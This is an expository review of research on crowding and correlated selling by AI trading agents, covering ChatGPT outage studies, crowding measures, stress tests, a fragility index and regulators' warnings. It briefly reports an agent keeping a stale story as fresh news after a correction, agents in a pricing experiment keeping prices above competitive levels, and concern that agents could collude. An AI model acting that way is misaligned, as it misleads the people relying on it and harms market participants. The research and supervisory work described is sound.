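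Two incidents show how an error can reach many agents. One DeepSeek agent mistook an article about a March attack for fresh news and published it in its notes. A second agent repeated it within two and a half minutes, and a third used it in its reasoning. A fourth checked the story and posted a correction, but three days later the first agent's notes still described the attack as new. On the last day, 1,633 research requests failed, affecting 190 agents in all 20 groups. All but one of the failures came from a single OpenAI service that the agents relied on for part of their research, even though their decision models came from different developers.

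Fayaz and colleagues work for Infinite Ascent, a Stockholm company that built the trading platform, and they have not published the underlying records. The accounts could hold only long positions, and no broker could demand repayment. Because paper orders do not move prices, no agent's sale caused another agent to lose money, and the loop gain was zero by design.

### Public contests between models

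The public trading contests that Ren and colleagues list provide little evidence about crowding when each model has only one agent. Such contests show how models differ, but crowding depends on how similarly many users of the same model behave.

One such contest, Agent Market Arena, found that an agent's design affects its behaviour more than its model does, according to Fayaz and colleagues. If so, funds that build different agents around one model could trade quite differently. This is compatible with what happened with TSM, since all the Opus agents had the same design. Another test, KTD-Fin, hid company names and dates so that models could not rely on their memory of past prices. Most of the agents' returns in that test came from exposure to the whole market and to common investment styles. Quantitative funds shared style exposures in 2007, so agents can crowd into the same styles even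 if their holdings look different.

### Buy recommendations in a falling market

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek for daily recommendations on 24 large US-listed stocks from 17 February to 24 November 2026. The period includes the sell-off in AI shares, in which Nvidia fell 47% and the Nasdaq 100 almost 20% between 7 October and 20 November. None of the models saw the others' recommendations.

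When all three models said either Buy or Sell about the same stock on the same day, they all said Buy in 97.0% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall, which Zhang defines as a decline in the Nasdaq 100 over roughly the previous month. The correlation between the models' errors was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent advisers. A majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent models of the same accuracy.

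The figures exaggerate how much the models agreed overall, because Zhang excluded every case in which any of them recommended holding the stock or gave no answer. Only 189 cases remained, although each model made hundreds of recommendations. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times, more than a quarter of its Buy and Sell calls, but few of these can be among the 189. So on most of the days when DeepSeek recommended selling a stock, at least one of the other two models recommended holding it or gave no answer. This matters because a trading agent that holds does not add to the selling.

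The correlation of 0.96 also overstates the similarity, much as Spiro's figure did for forecasts. Two advisers who always say Buy have an error correlation of 1, even if one of them never reads the news. The 0.96 reflects shared optimism about shares more than similar analysis of companies.

Claude stayed almost as optimistic after prices fell, with Buys going from 100% of its Buy and Sell calls in calm markets to 98%. Gemini's share of Buys fell from 97% to 88% and DeepSeek's from 82% to 68%. The models thus typically kept recommending purchases when prices fell, but they differed in how much they turned to selling. That difference would have spread sales out if each model had controlled a similar amount of money.

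When agents buy while others sell, they support prices at first but also build up larger positions. Zhang calculated the result of buying $500,000 of a stock on every Buy recommendation from Claude and never selling. The buyer would have spent $544 million and lost $64 million. With a limit of five purchases per stock, the buyer would have spent $54.5 million and lost $0.4 million. A fund that kept buying with borrowed money could therefore reach its lender's limits with a very large position left to sell, even without a sell recommendation from its model.

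The evidence comes from one person's trading system and a list of mostly technology stocks, which Zhang added to during the year. A bullish tendency is less surprising for well-known companies that had done well than for a random selection. The models also gave recommendations rather than managing portfolios with cash limits and losses.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Investors do not publish which orders they based on a chatbot's advice, but researchers can use outages to study its effect on trading. If ChatGPT fails for technical reasons unrelated to the stock market, any sudden change in trading probably comes from people who can no longer use it.

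Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, were among the first to use this method. SMU, the Singapore university where they did the research, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. The drop was larger for companies with fresh news and for those with more short-term institutional owners, according to the paper's abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). So both professional and private investors seem to have used ChatGPT.

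In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026), Xiaoxue He looked directly for more similar trading by comparing 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day on the previous five trading days. For example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41 p.m. New York time on 20 March 2023 and stayed down until after the market closed. He compared that period with the same 40 five-minute intervals on 13, 14, 16 and 17 March, leaving out 15 March because ChatGPT had also failed that day. Comparing outages with the same times on other days removes the effects of differences between companies and of the usual changes in trading over the day.

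The study identifies private investors' trades by their prices. Brokers often execute these orders away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the public price, so an off-exchange trade at $19.998 is probably a private investor's purchase. The number of such trades fell by 6.3% during outages. There was no significant drop when the analysis was repeated as if each outage had happened one day earlier.

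Stocks also moved together less when ChatGPT was down. A single common factor explained 17.0% of the variation in stock returns at normal times and 11.4% during outages. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5% during outages, and company-specific volatility fell by 12%. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT gives many people similar views, so their mistakes move stocks together instead of cancelling out.

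If this is right, orders should also be more one-sided when ChatGPT is working, but the direct test does not show that. The size of the gap between private investors' purchases and sales did not change significantly during outages, and the estimate points to slightly larger gaps without ChatGPT. The gap fluctuated less when ChatGPT was available. Xiaoxue He interprets this as a sign of similar decisions, but investors can buy and sell steadily without all being on the same side.

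The drop in market-wide volatility is also surprisingly large for a 6% drop in private investors' trades. The study has about 1.6 million observations, but all stocks share the same market on the same day, so for market-wide volatility it effectively compares 21 outages with about a hundred ordinary periods. A few unusually calm or turbulent days could change the estimate a lot.

The same study found that private investors tend to trade against overnight price moves, for instance by buying a stock that has dropped. They responded to such moves more than five times as strongly during ChatGPT outages, so fewer of them may have taken the other side of other people's trades when ChatGPT was available. Trading costs also fell during outages, which is consistent with more investors being willing to take the other side. A shortage of such investors probably worsened the losses in August 2007.

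### Better information or shared mistakes

Cheng and colleagues and Xiaoxue He both found that orders moved prices less and prices fluctuated less during ChatGPT outages, but they explain this in opposite ways. Cheng and colleagues argue that ChatGPT helps investors understand companies, so without it fewer orders carry useful information and prices react less. Xiaoxue He argues that prices fluctuate less during outages because ChatGPT makes investors overreact together.

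Later price movements can help decide between these explanations. If orders contain real information, prices should stay at their new level, whereas an overreaction should fade. In Xiaoxue He's data, prices fell for some minutes after heavy selling by private investors outside ChatGPT outages, then recovered within three to five days. The recovery seemed weaker after sales made during outages, which fits a shared overreaction. But the estimated difference was less than two standard errors from zero, so the evidence is thin, and purchases made with ChatGPT available showed no such reversal. Cheng and colleagues report that trading with ChatGPT made prices more informative in the long run.

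*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* sets out a model in which wider use of language models first makes prices more accurate, because orders contain more information, and later less accurate, because the users' errors are correlated. The paper also estimates each company's exposure to ChatGPT from trading during outages. Prices of more exposed companies became more efficient after ChatGPT's launch, but the gain peaked after about ten and a half months. That timing fits the model, though competition or a change in who was using ChatGPT could also have produced the peak.

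Users of one model may not all get the same advice. In *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ecker, Li and colleagues (2025) examined real conversations about stocks on an AI platform and found that differences between users explained most of the variation in the answers' characteristics. This is relevant to Kohli's assumption about how much personal circumstances change an agent's advice, although answers can differ in detail or style and still recommend the same stock.

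The tone of the answers also matched the same day's stock returns. Wu, one of the researchers, warns in a CUHK Business School article that the AI mostly reflects the market's existing mood, so the match may not mean that the answers moved prices. If a stock has risen all morning and the news about it is positive, the answers will be positive too.

### Trading after ChatGPT's launch

Outages are too short to show how markets change as people get used to a new tool. Other researchers compare trading before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The better studies also compare companies that the tool should affect a lot with companies that it should affect little. Suppose the imbalance between buying and selling rises from 20% to 26% of volume in the first group and from 20% to 22% in the second. The first group would probably have had the same two-point rise without ChatGPT, so the estimated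 effect is the remaining four percentage points.

One such study, a 2026 paper by J. Wang that Zhang cites, found that orders for shares in companies that are hard to understand became more one-sided after the launch. We would expect this if many people asked the same model to explain these companies and got similar wrong answers. We would also expect it if the answers were similar and correct, since investors who all understand bad news will all want to sell. One-sided orders alone therefore do not show that the model misled anyone.

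University at Buffalo School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes a similar pattern. In companies where AI could do more to help investors interpret public documents, order imbalances increased after the launch and private investors traded more alike. But trading costs fell and short-term volatility became more stable. In the outage data, by contrast, trading costs and volatility were higher when people could use ChatGPT. Trading can evidently become more similar without making ordinary days more turbulent. Danielsson and Uthemann's theory predicts calmer ordinary days but worse crises. Neither the outages nor the launch coincided with a crisis, so this evidence cannot test the second prediction.

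Simple before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence. CXO Advisory's *AIs Changing Markets?* summarises one covering the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. Volatility fell and trading became easier for companies with a lot of available information, while little changed for other companies. The year before the launch included most of the 2022 market decline, so volatility might have fallen even without ChatGPT.

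*Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2–4% more a year than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk. That gives other funds a strong reason to adopt it too. The higher returns don't show that the adopters avoided crowding, because prices rise as more funds buy the same stocks, and the losses come only when they sell.

### The sell-off of October and November 2026

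Many investors were already using language models when AI shares fell, so the sell-off would be a useful test if orders from AI agents could be identified. On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and ended its worst week in more than 18 months. *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) attributes the decline to high share prices, doubts about spending on AI and the results of the American midterm elections. AFP's *Tech firms suffer bloodbath as US midterms fuel AI fears* (2026) also links the fall of 5 November to the elections, and neither explanation involves AI agents selling together.

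This is weak evidence on whether agents contributed, since journalists cannot see how investors reached their decisions. Regulators can see more, but Ren and colleagues point out that official order records show what an agent ordered, not why. An agent that sold because of a shared misreading would leave the same kind of record as a person who sold because of the elections.

Private investors did change direction together. *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026) reports that customers of the trading app Robinhood sold more individual shares, net of purchases, on 20 November than on any other day that year, after buying heavily the day before. Some may have asked a chatbot what to do, but a 3.7% fall in the market is reason enough for many people to sell. Kawa also notes that option prices implied only a modest increase in how closely the stocks in the S&P 500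 would move together. That suggests investors were selling AI companies more than they were selling everything. Common volatility rules would produce the broader kind of selling.

The recommendations in Zhang's study are a little evidence against the idea that the models started the selling. Claude still recommended buying in almost every case, and only DeepSeek had clearly turned towards selling. An investor who followed Claude would have been buying as prices fell. That investor might still have had to sell because of a margin call or a risk overlay, but none of these studies observed an agent with borrowed money in that position.

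Outages could also help. Zhang's system could not get answers from Claude on 23 and 24 November, just after the worst week. If other customers had the same problem, researchers could compare trading during the outage with trading at the same hours on earlier days, as in the ChatGPT studies. Stocks that Claude had been recommending should have lost more buyers during the outage than similar stocks it had not recommended.

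## Measuring crowding in funds and among agents

Economists have tried for decades to measure crowding among human investors, mostly without complete data on what those investors own. *Zooming In on Equity Factor Crowding* (2020) calls crowding "somewhat paradoxical" because every purchase has a seller, so investors as a whole cannot all be buying. A researcher therefore has to pick a group, such as pension funds or hedge funds, and compare its trades with everyone else's. With AI agents, the group could be all those that run on one base model.

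### Four measures and three portfolios

Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The impact of institutional trading on stock prices*, measured whether fund managers trade in the same direction. For each stock and each quarter they calculated

$$H=\left|\frac{B}{B+S}-p\right|-AF,$$

where B is the number of managers who increased their holding of the stock, S is the number who reduced it, and p is the share of purchases among all the managers' trades that quarter. Even managers who trade independently will sometimes end up on the same side, so the formula subtracts AF, the average imbalance that chance alone would produce. For example, suppose half of all trades are purchases and two managers both buy a stock. The imbalance is 0.5, but two independent managers would match half the time, so AF is 0.25 and H is also 0.25.

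The measure counts managers, so a $1 million purchase has the same weight as a $1 billion one. It also covers only changes in holdings, so H does not detect identical positions that managers built up last year and have not changed since.

Portfolio overlap compares the positions in two portfolios directly. Fayaz and colleagues calculated it for agents by taking the smaller of the two portfolio weights for each stock and adding these up, and the same method works for funds. However, overlap does not account for how easy the stocks are to sell.

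Dividing holdings by trading volume takes this into account. Chincarini, Lazo Paz and Moneta (2023) use it as their main measure of crowding:

$$\text{days to exit}=\frac{\text{dollars the group holds in the stock}}{\text{dollars of the stock traded on an average day}}.$$

They compare it to a crowded room, where the time needed to get out depends partly on how many people are inside. In an invented example, three $100 million funds own the same three stocks in different amounts.

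| Stock | Fund 1 | Fund 2 | Fund 3 | Normal trading per day | Days to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical company | $30m | $20m | none | $5m | 10 |
| Retailer | $20m | $60m | $40m | $40m | 3 |
| Bank | $50m | $20m | $60m | $1,000m | 0.13 |

Funds 1 and 3 have the highest overlap, at 70%, but most of it is in the bank, and all three funds together could sell their holdings in the bank within about an hour of normal trading. Funds 1 and 2 overlap by only 60%, but they share the chemical company, which is much harder to sell. Their combined holding in it equals ten days of normal trading, and selling it would take longer than that because they cannot account for every sale in the market. Suppose all three funds bought more of the bank this quarter and did not trade the chemical company. The herding measure is then 0.25 for the bank and undefined for the chemical company, because it is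 calculated from trades.

None of these three measures includes borrowing. If Fund 2 has a leverage of six and the others have no debt, Fund 2 is far more likely to sell first. Researchers rarely have data on leverage and usually rely on quarterly reports, known as 13F filings in the United States, in which large investment managers list their shareholdings. Lou and Polk (2022) point out in *Comomentum* that researchers can see little of investors' borrowing, short positions and derivatives, and that nobody knows exactly which investors follow a given strategy.

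Lou and Polk therefore looked for the effects of crowding in prices. If many funds buy and sell the same stocks together, the prices of those stocks should move together more than their businesses would explain. In the example, if Funds 1 and 2 sell everything over a few weeks, shares in the chemical company and the retailer may fall at the same time even though the two businesses have little in common.

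Their test case was momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners and shorting recent losers. Each month they took the tenth of stocks with the highest returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month, and the tenth with the lowest. From a year of weekly returns they removed the part explained by each stock's industry and by three common factors: the whole market, company size and the gap between cheap and expensive stocks. They then correlated each stock's remaining return with that of the rest of its group. Their measure is the average for the two groups,

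$$\text{comomentum}=\tfrac12\left(\bar\rho_{\text{winners}}+\bar\rho_{\text{losers}}\right).$$

The measure averaged 0.092 from 1965 on and ranged from 0.037 to 0.241. The method needs no data on holdings, but it requires knowing which stocks the strategy would choose. News that affects a group of stocks for reasons outside the three factors can also raise the measure. *Radical Complexity* (2021) proposes a related approach that reconstructs the trades a strategy would have made and correlates them with price changes to estimate what its users cost each other.

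### How well the measures have predicted losses

Lakonishok and colleagues found very little herding among 341 managers of 769 American pension funds from 1985 to 1989. The average H was 0.027, meaning that typically about 53% of the managers traded in one direction and 47% in the other. The median was 0.001. Herding was somewhat stronger in the stocks of small companies, but over 95% of the trading was in large ones. Changes in the funds' holdings were not strongly related to stock returns in the same quarter. The study could have missed herding within a quarter, because managers who all sold in one week and bought back the next month would show no change.

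Comomentum has a better record. In the year after months when comomentum was in its highest fifth, a momentum strategy earned 12.7 percentage points less than in the year after months when it was in its lowest fifth. In the second year, the gap was about 13 points. Returns after high readings were also more volatile and more prone to large losses. To check whether crowding was the likely reason, Lou and Polk repeated the test on data from 1927 to 1964, when institutions owned little of the stock market, and found that the measure had no predictive power. After 1980, the reversal was stronger in stocks with more institutional owners.

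The top fifth of the sample covers only about nine years' worth of months, many of them close together, for instance during the technology boom around 2000. The result therefore depends on fewer separate episodes than the number of months suggests, although it holds when 2008 and 2009 are left out. The losses also took up to two years to appear, so the measure would not have helped a fund decide which week to sell. When Lou and Polk built the same measure for value investing, which buys stocks that look cheap, high readings preceded higher returns, so a high reading is not a warning for every strategy. This fits Stein's argument that crowding is most dangerous in strategies without an independent estimate of what a stock is worth.

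Research on hedge funds gives the most direct evidence on crashes. *Crowded Trades and Tail Risk* (Brown, Howard and Lundblad, 2022) used a database of hedge funds' positions to sort American stocks by crowding, and compared the returns of the most and least crowded. According to a 2019 summary of the paper, stocks more exposed to crowding fell further when the whole market was in distress, and this exposure helps to explain why some hedge funds had unusually large losses. *Model-Free Market Risk Hedging Using Crowding Networks* (2023) measures crowding with a network that links each fund to the stocks it owns, and cites earlier work in which crowded stocks were more volatile afterwards.

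Barroso, Edelen and Karehnke (2020), in *Crowding and Tail Risk in Momentum Returns*, looked for the same danger in momentum strategies and did not find it. They used 13F filings from 1980 to 2015 and classified an institution as a momentum investor if its trades had followed past returns for four quarters in a row. They measured the size of this group in six ways, based on the number of institutions, the money they managed and the amount they traded.

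A larger crowd predicted lower average returns, as Lou and Polk found, but not crashes. The chance of a very bad quarter rose with crowding in 22 of 24 tests, though reliably in only four. Lower average returns would explain this rise, because the chance of a very good quarter did not fall by a significantly different amount. Barroso and colleagues also examined the volatility of returns, their tendency towards large losses and the frequency of extreme values. One result was consistent with crowding causing crashes, and nine were in the opposite direction. Recent volatility was a much better predictor. Institutions had not crowded into momentum before it crashed in the spring of 2009 and, if anything, had pulled back.

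Barroso and colleagues suggest that crowding was not linked to crashes because experienced investors leave a strategy when it becomes dangerous, so the crowd shrinks before a crash. Measurement problems may also be partly responsible. About 10% of institutions counted as momentum investors in a typical quarter, but an institution that ignored past returns would still qualify 6.25% of the time by chance, so much of the measured crowd may not have been following the strategy. However, the same data predicted lower average returns, which makes measurement problems a less likely explanation for the missing link to crashes. The momentum gap, a warning signal based on past returns, predicted crashes just as well after Barroso and colleagues removed the part related to their crowding measures. Signals based on prices may therefore work for reasons other than crowding.

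Crowding can also push prices up. In *Crowded trades, market clustering, and price instability*, Van Kralingen, Garlaschelli and colleagues (2020) used detailed trading records to measure how similarly any two investors traded a stock. More overlap led to more extreme returns, particularly large gains, so a supervisor who checked only for sudden falls would have missed most of the effect.

The positive and negative findings on crashes conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Brown and colleagues found that crowded stocks do worse once the market is in distress. Barroso and colleagues asked whether crowding by itself leads to crashes, and did not test it in combination with borrowing. Crowding and heavy borrowing occurred together in August 2007. So a crowding measure can indicate which positions will lose most if forced selling starts, but it is a poor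 guide to when it will start.

### Testing agents before they trade

An agent's owner can cheaply put it through the same crisis a hundred times with small changes, which nobody can do with a human fund manager. The seven-model panel by Ross and colleagues suggests how. They describe estimating each model's normal response to mispricing on one set of scenarios, then using another set to correlate the parts of the models' trades that those responses don't explain. The second set guards against an estimate that merely fits the quirks of the first.

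A stress test for crowding should measure how closely the agents' total sales correlate with one another, as well as how closely these leftovers do, because a sale lowers the price whether or not it was justified. The tester gives every agent a portfolio and the same bad news, such as a 5% market fall with rising volatility, and records what fraction of each stock it sells. The test should use complete agents, with their instructions, tools and risk overlays, because two agents built on the same model may have very different selling rules.

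Correlation alone can mislead because it ignores how much each agent sells. If one agent sells 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of its shares in four scenarios and another sells 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, their sales have a correlation of 1, though the second agent sells ten times as large a share of its holdings. The tester should also compare total sales with normal trading volume. In the three-fund example, if the agents of Funds 1 and 2 both sold half of their shares in the chemical company, they would sell $25 million, or five days' worth of trading. If they both sold half of their shares in the bank instead, the $35 million would be less than 4% of a day's trading.

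The choice of scenarios also affects the measured correlation. If half of them are harmless and half are catastrophic, any two sensible agents will have highly correlated sales. Agents built on unrelated models, or human managers given a small sample of the same scenarios, would provide a baseline. With 64 scenarios, two agents whose sales are unrelated can easily have a measured correlation of 0.2 by chance, and detecting a true correlation of 0.1 takes about 400 scenarios.

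Invented crises are safer test scenarios than past ones, because models may have learned in training how past crises ended. An agent that recognises March 2020 may hold its shares because its training data covered the recovery in prices. Ren and colleagues cite a test called HindsightBench, in which all six models from 2026 used knowledge of later events when old economic data included its date. Removing names and dates helps only partly, because in another study they cite, models inferred both from small clues.

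Testers also have to run each scenario several times because an agent's decisions can vary between runs. In more than 4,700 reruns that Ren and colleagues describe, leading models made the same decision on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time.

Testers could extend the test to estimate the loop gain, which is the size of the further fall caused by an initial fall in price, as a fraction of the initial fall. The tester adds up the agents' sales, estimates how far they would lower the price, and shows the agents the new price. If a 5% fall leads to sales that lower the price by another 1%, the loop gain is about 0.2. The estimate would omit selling by everyone outside the test and would become outdated whenever a developer updated the model. Nobody appears to have run such a test on a large group of agents from competing firms.

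Another advantage of agents over human funds is that their owners can record, at least in part, where the agents' ideas came from. In 2007 no outsider could have listed which managers had learned from the same research or bought the same risk model, but an agent's logs can show which base model and version made a decision. The record should cover every model involved. In the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, the four families of agents all used the same few research models, so a label such as "Grok" or "Opus" identified only the model that made the final decision.

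Knowing the base model would also help with price-based measures of crowding. Lou and Polk could study momentum because anyone can work out which stocks a momentum investor would buy. Similarly, a researcher could have a base model rank stocks in the same way every month, then check whether the top-ranked stocks move together more than known factors explain. If they did so only after many investors started using the model, that would be evidence of crowding, and the researcher would not need access to anyone's portfolio to find it.

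### Separating copying from common causes

An isolated baseline is useful only if its agents have the same instructions, tools, capital and schedule as the communicating agents, so that communication is the only difference.

In the experiment by Fayaz and colleagues, two communicating agents from the same group traded the same stock in the same direction on 21% of mornings. Isolated pairs did so on 11% of mornings, so about half of the similarity would probably have existed without communication. Agents also used the same wording without copying each other. Among pairs that had started their sessions too close together to read each other's posts, 14% shared a new phrase of at least eight words, because they had received the same research or filled in similar templates.

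The baseline overlap among isolated agents built on the same model reflects both the shared model and shared information. A tester can separate these effects by adding isolated agents built on different models. Suppose portfolios overlap by 8% among isolated agents with different models, 14% among isolated agents with the same model, and 35% once agents with the same model can communicate. The shared model then adds 6 percentage points and communication adds 21. The remaining 8 points come from shared news and tools, popular stocks, and whatever models from different developers have in common.

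The reason everyone is selling a stock makes no difference to its price, but it matters for choosing a remedy, because restricting messages between agents would not affect the first 14 points.

One isolated group per model, as in that experiment, is too few for a reliable baseline, because its members may happen to favour the same stock. In a real market, an agent that cannot read its rivals' messages still sees the price drop when they sell, and may sell too. A firm could get closer to a true baseline by running a second copy of its agent that receives the same data but sends no orders, though this copy would still see prices that other agents had moved.

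### Why counting providers misleads

The simplest way to monitor monoculture is to count how many firms use each developer's model, but crowding depends on which models decide the firms' trades. If three developers each supply a third of all fund managers, provider concentration is 0.33. If two of those models mostly write emails and the third decides 90% of the trades, concentration weighted by trades is about 0.82. Counting products can also understate concentration because, as Kohli notes, several consumer chatbots run on the same underlying model.

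Even a perfect count of models would treat those from different developers as unrelated. In the panel of seven models by Ross and colleagues, the residual parts of the models' trades had an average correlation of about 0.48, although most pairs of models came from different developers. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, the seven models are equivalent to only 1.8 unrelated ones.

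The count also stays the same when agents built on a different model start placing most of the orders, as happened in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets when the wording of an announcement changed. A supervisor would have to measure orders to notice the shift.

### An index based on total orders

Kohli proposes a fragility index that does not require knowing which models anyone uses. It combines the total orders of AI agents with public prices:

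$$FI=10{,}000\times\frac{Y\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\operatorname{sd}(q)}}{1-\kappa}.$$

Here q is the agents' combined net buying or selling each day as a fraction of normal trading volume, and sd(q) is its standard deviation. The market's daily volatility is σ, the price-impact constant is Y and the loop gain is κ. The factor of 10,000 converts the result to basis points.

A supervisor would estimate κ by measuring how much the agents sell after a fall in the market, then how much that selling lowers prices. If agents typically sell 2% of a day's volume after a 1% fall, and selling that much lowers prices by 0.1%, κ is 0.1. With a daily volatility of 1.2%, Y equal to 1 and orders that typically vary by 4% of daily volume, the index is 24 basis points before the loop gain is applied and 27 after. If the agents' orders become four times as variable, the index doubles.

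Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated economies, each run for five years, with randomly chosen features such as the agents' share of the market, the number of providers and the kinds of risk rules. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict the severity of the agents' selling in the second half. Kohli derived the prediction formula from 160 of the economies and tested it on the other 80.

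The table shows each measure's R², the fraction of the variation in severity that it predicted across those 80 economies. An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means a forecast no better than always guessing the average.

| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without the loop gain | 0.56 |
| Variability of agents' total orders | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
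| Correlation of agents' views | 0.12 |
| Correlation of agents' trades | 0.01 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 |

The index was clearly the best of these measures, but its forecasts still missed by 39 basis points on average, when the typical value to predict was 87. The loop gain added nothing because it was close to zero in most of the economies. If feedback were stronger in real markets, the loop gain could matter much more.

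Surprisingly, the correlation of agents' trades predicted almost nothing. A likely reason is that the agents' share of the market varied so much between economies. Agents that trade in perfect unison do little damage if they own 1% of the market, while loosely coordinated agents with 15% can do a lot. Correlation would probably be more useful for comparing markets where agents own similar shares. The table therefore shows that a similarity measure is a poor warning if it leaves out how much money the agents hold, not that similarity is harmless.

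Provider concentration was also at a disadvantage because Kohli was predicting falls in the whole market, whereas in the same simulation provider concentration strongly affected the damage from one provider's error. The index had an advantage because its formula comes from the same square-root rule that sets prices in the simulated economies. An R² of 0.56 is good evidence that the formula summarises the simulation well, but real markets may follow other rules.

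A calm period could also produce a falsely low reading. If every agent sells when volatility passes 20%, but volatility has stayed at 12% for two years, the agents' past orders won't reflect that rule. Stress scenarios could reveal it, which is a good reason to use both methods. The index also wouldn't have given much warning of losses like those of August 2007, when the market as a whole hardly moved at first. Kohli acknowledges that detecting crowding in single stocks would require the agents' total orders for each stock.

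### Adding up orders without revealing clients

No firm can calculate the agents' total orders by itself, and firms do not want to show each other, or perhaps even a regulator, what their clients are doing. Kohli suggests secure aggregation, a cryptographic method for computing a sum without revealing the numbers that go into it.

Suppose that on one day the agents on three platforms sell $50 million, $20 million and $30 million more than they buy. Each pair of platforms secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If platforms A and B choose 400, B and C choose 150, and A and C choose 90, the reports are

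- A: 50 + 400 + 90 = 540
- B: 20 − 400 + 150 = −230
- C: 30 − 150 − 90 = −210.

Each report is meaningless on its own, but together they add up to 100 because the random numbers cancel out. The supervisor learns that the agents sold $100 million in total but learns nothing about any single platform.

The total could still reveal a very large client's trades, so Kohli adds a small amount of random noise. This technique, called differential privacy, limits how much anyone can learn about a single client from the published figures.

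The same kind of sum can also measure how similar the clients' trades are. Each platform first divides every client's trade by that client's usual trade size, so that large clients do not dominate. If S is the daily sum of these adjusted trades over N clients, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N^2}{\text{average of }S^2}.$$

If 1,000 clients trade independently, most of their purchases and sales cancel, S² averages 1,000, and the effective number of clients is 1,000. If they all trade identically, S² averages 1,000,000 and the effective number is 1. An average of 500,000 means the clients are equivalent to two independent ones.

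Noise hardly affects this estimate when there are many clients. Under the strictest privacy setting Kohli tried, the typical error was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with ten million. A single day's total is more sensitive to noise. When Kohli used it to trigger an automatic limit on agents' trading, noise under the strictest setting triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients, but on no extra days with a million or more.

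The method protects data but does not check them, so a platform that reports a false number will change the total without anyone noticing. Kohli assumes that the platforms implement the method correctly and do not work together to uncover another platform's figures. A total can also hide crowding if groups of agents trade in opposite directions, as the Mistral and Qwen agents did in Li and Bandyopadhyay's markets.

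### Who holds the data

Most of the information needed to measure crowding among agents already exists, but different organisations hold it.

| Information | Who has it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades | brokers, exchanges and regulators | the model behind each order and the reason for it |
| Shareholdings of large American investors | anyone, from quarterly filings | borrowing, short positions and changes within the quarter |
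| Model versions, instructions and risk rules | each firm, for its own agents | a comparison across firms |
| Total orders of all AI agents | nobody | a system for collecting them |

Ren and colleagues point out that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd. Checking firms one at a time can also miss problems that agents cause together. In a lending simulation they cite, every agent passed its own discrimination test, but together the agents still disadvantaged one group of borrowers. Similarly, each fund's agent could stay within its own risk limits while the agents together held more of a stock than the market could absorb.

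Agents' explanations cannot replace this information. In a pricing experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, the model whose stated reasoning was most faithful to its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. A supervisor who read only such agents' reasoning could easily miss the combined effect of their decisions.

Researchers have barely used the standard measures on agents. Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied either the herding measure of Lakonishok and colleagues or the correlation of agents' positions to live trading by agents. Fayaz and colleagues came closest by measuring overlap at live prices, but they used paper-trading accounts. Some public contests between models record real trades on a blockchain, where anyone can check them. If many agents in such a contest used the same model, those records would be enough to calculate the herding measure for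 that model.

Supervisors also still rely on simulation. According to Ren and colleagues, the Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI agents might herd under stress. Kohli could not calibrate the fragility index with real data on agents' total orders, because such data do not yet exist at scale.

Anyone collecting data on agents' trading would first have to decide which orders to count. An order that an agent places by itself clearly counts. It is less clear whether to include an order that a person enters by hand after asking a chatbot which shares to sell, which is how most private investors who use these tools still seem to trade. Brokers record such orders the same way as any other customer's, so a total limited to fully automatic agents could leave out much of the selling that a shared model causes.

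## Diversity requirements and other ways to reduce correlated selling

Financial authorities have warned for years that AI traders could sell at the same time, but no major market appears to require rival firms to use different models. Other possible remedies would change how much the agents' owners borrow, or when and how fast the agents sell.

### What authorities have said

According to Kohli's summary, Gensler and Bailey argued in 2020 that herding could increase if firms relied on uniform deep-learning models, the type of AI that includes today's language models. Gensler became chair of the main US markets regulator the following year. In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, warned that AI could threaten stability through concentration and correlation. In December 2025, the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board,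 the EU body that monitors dangers to the whole financial system, listed model uniformity as a risk.

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) considers two ways in which firms' use of AI models could endanger financial stability. Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports his concern that semi-autonomous "deep trading agents" could collude or amplify outside shocks, and his warning that heads of trading would be responsible if anything went wrong. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that AI in markets did not yet pose a systemic risk. He said that if the Bank became concerned, it would tend to talk to the firms first and then to regulators.

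The same committee later accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), promised tests focused on herding. In June 2026, its deputy governor for financial stability warned in the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said. Seers (2026) describes this as a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

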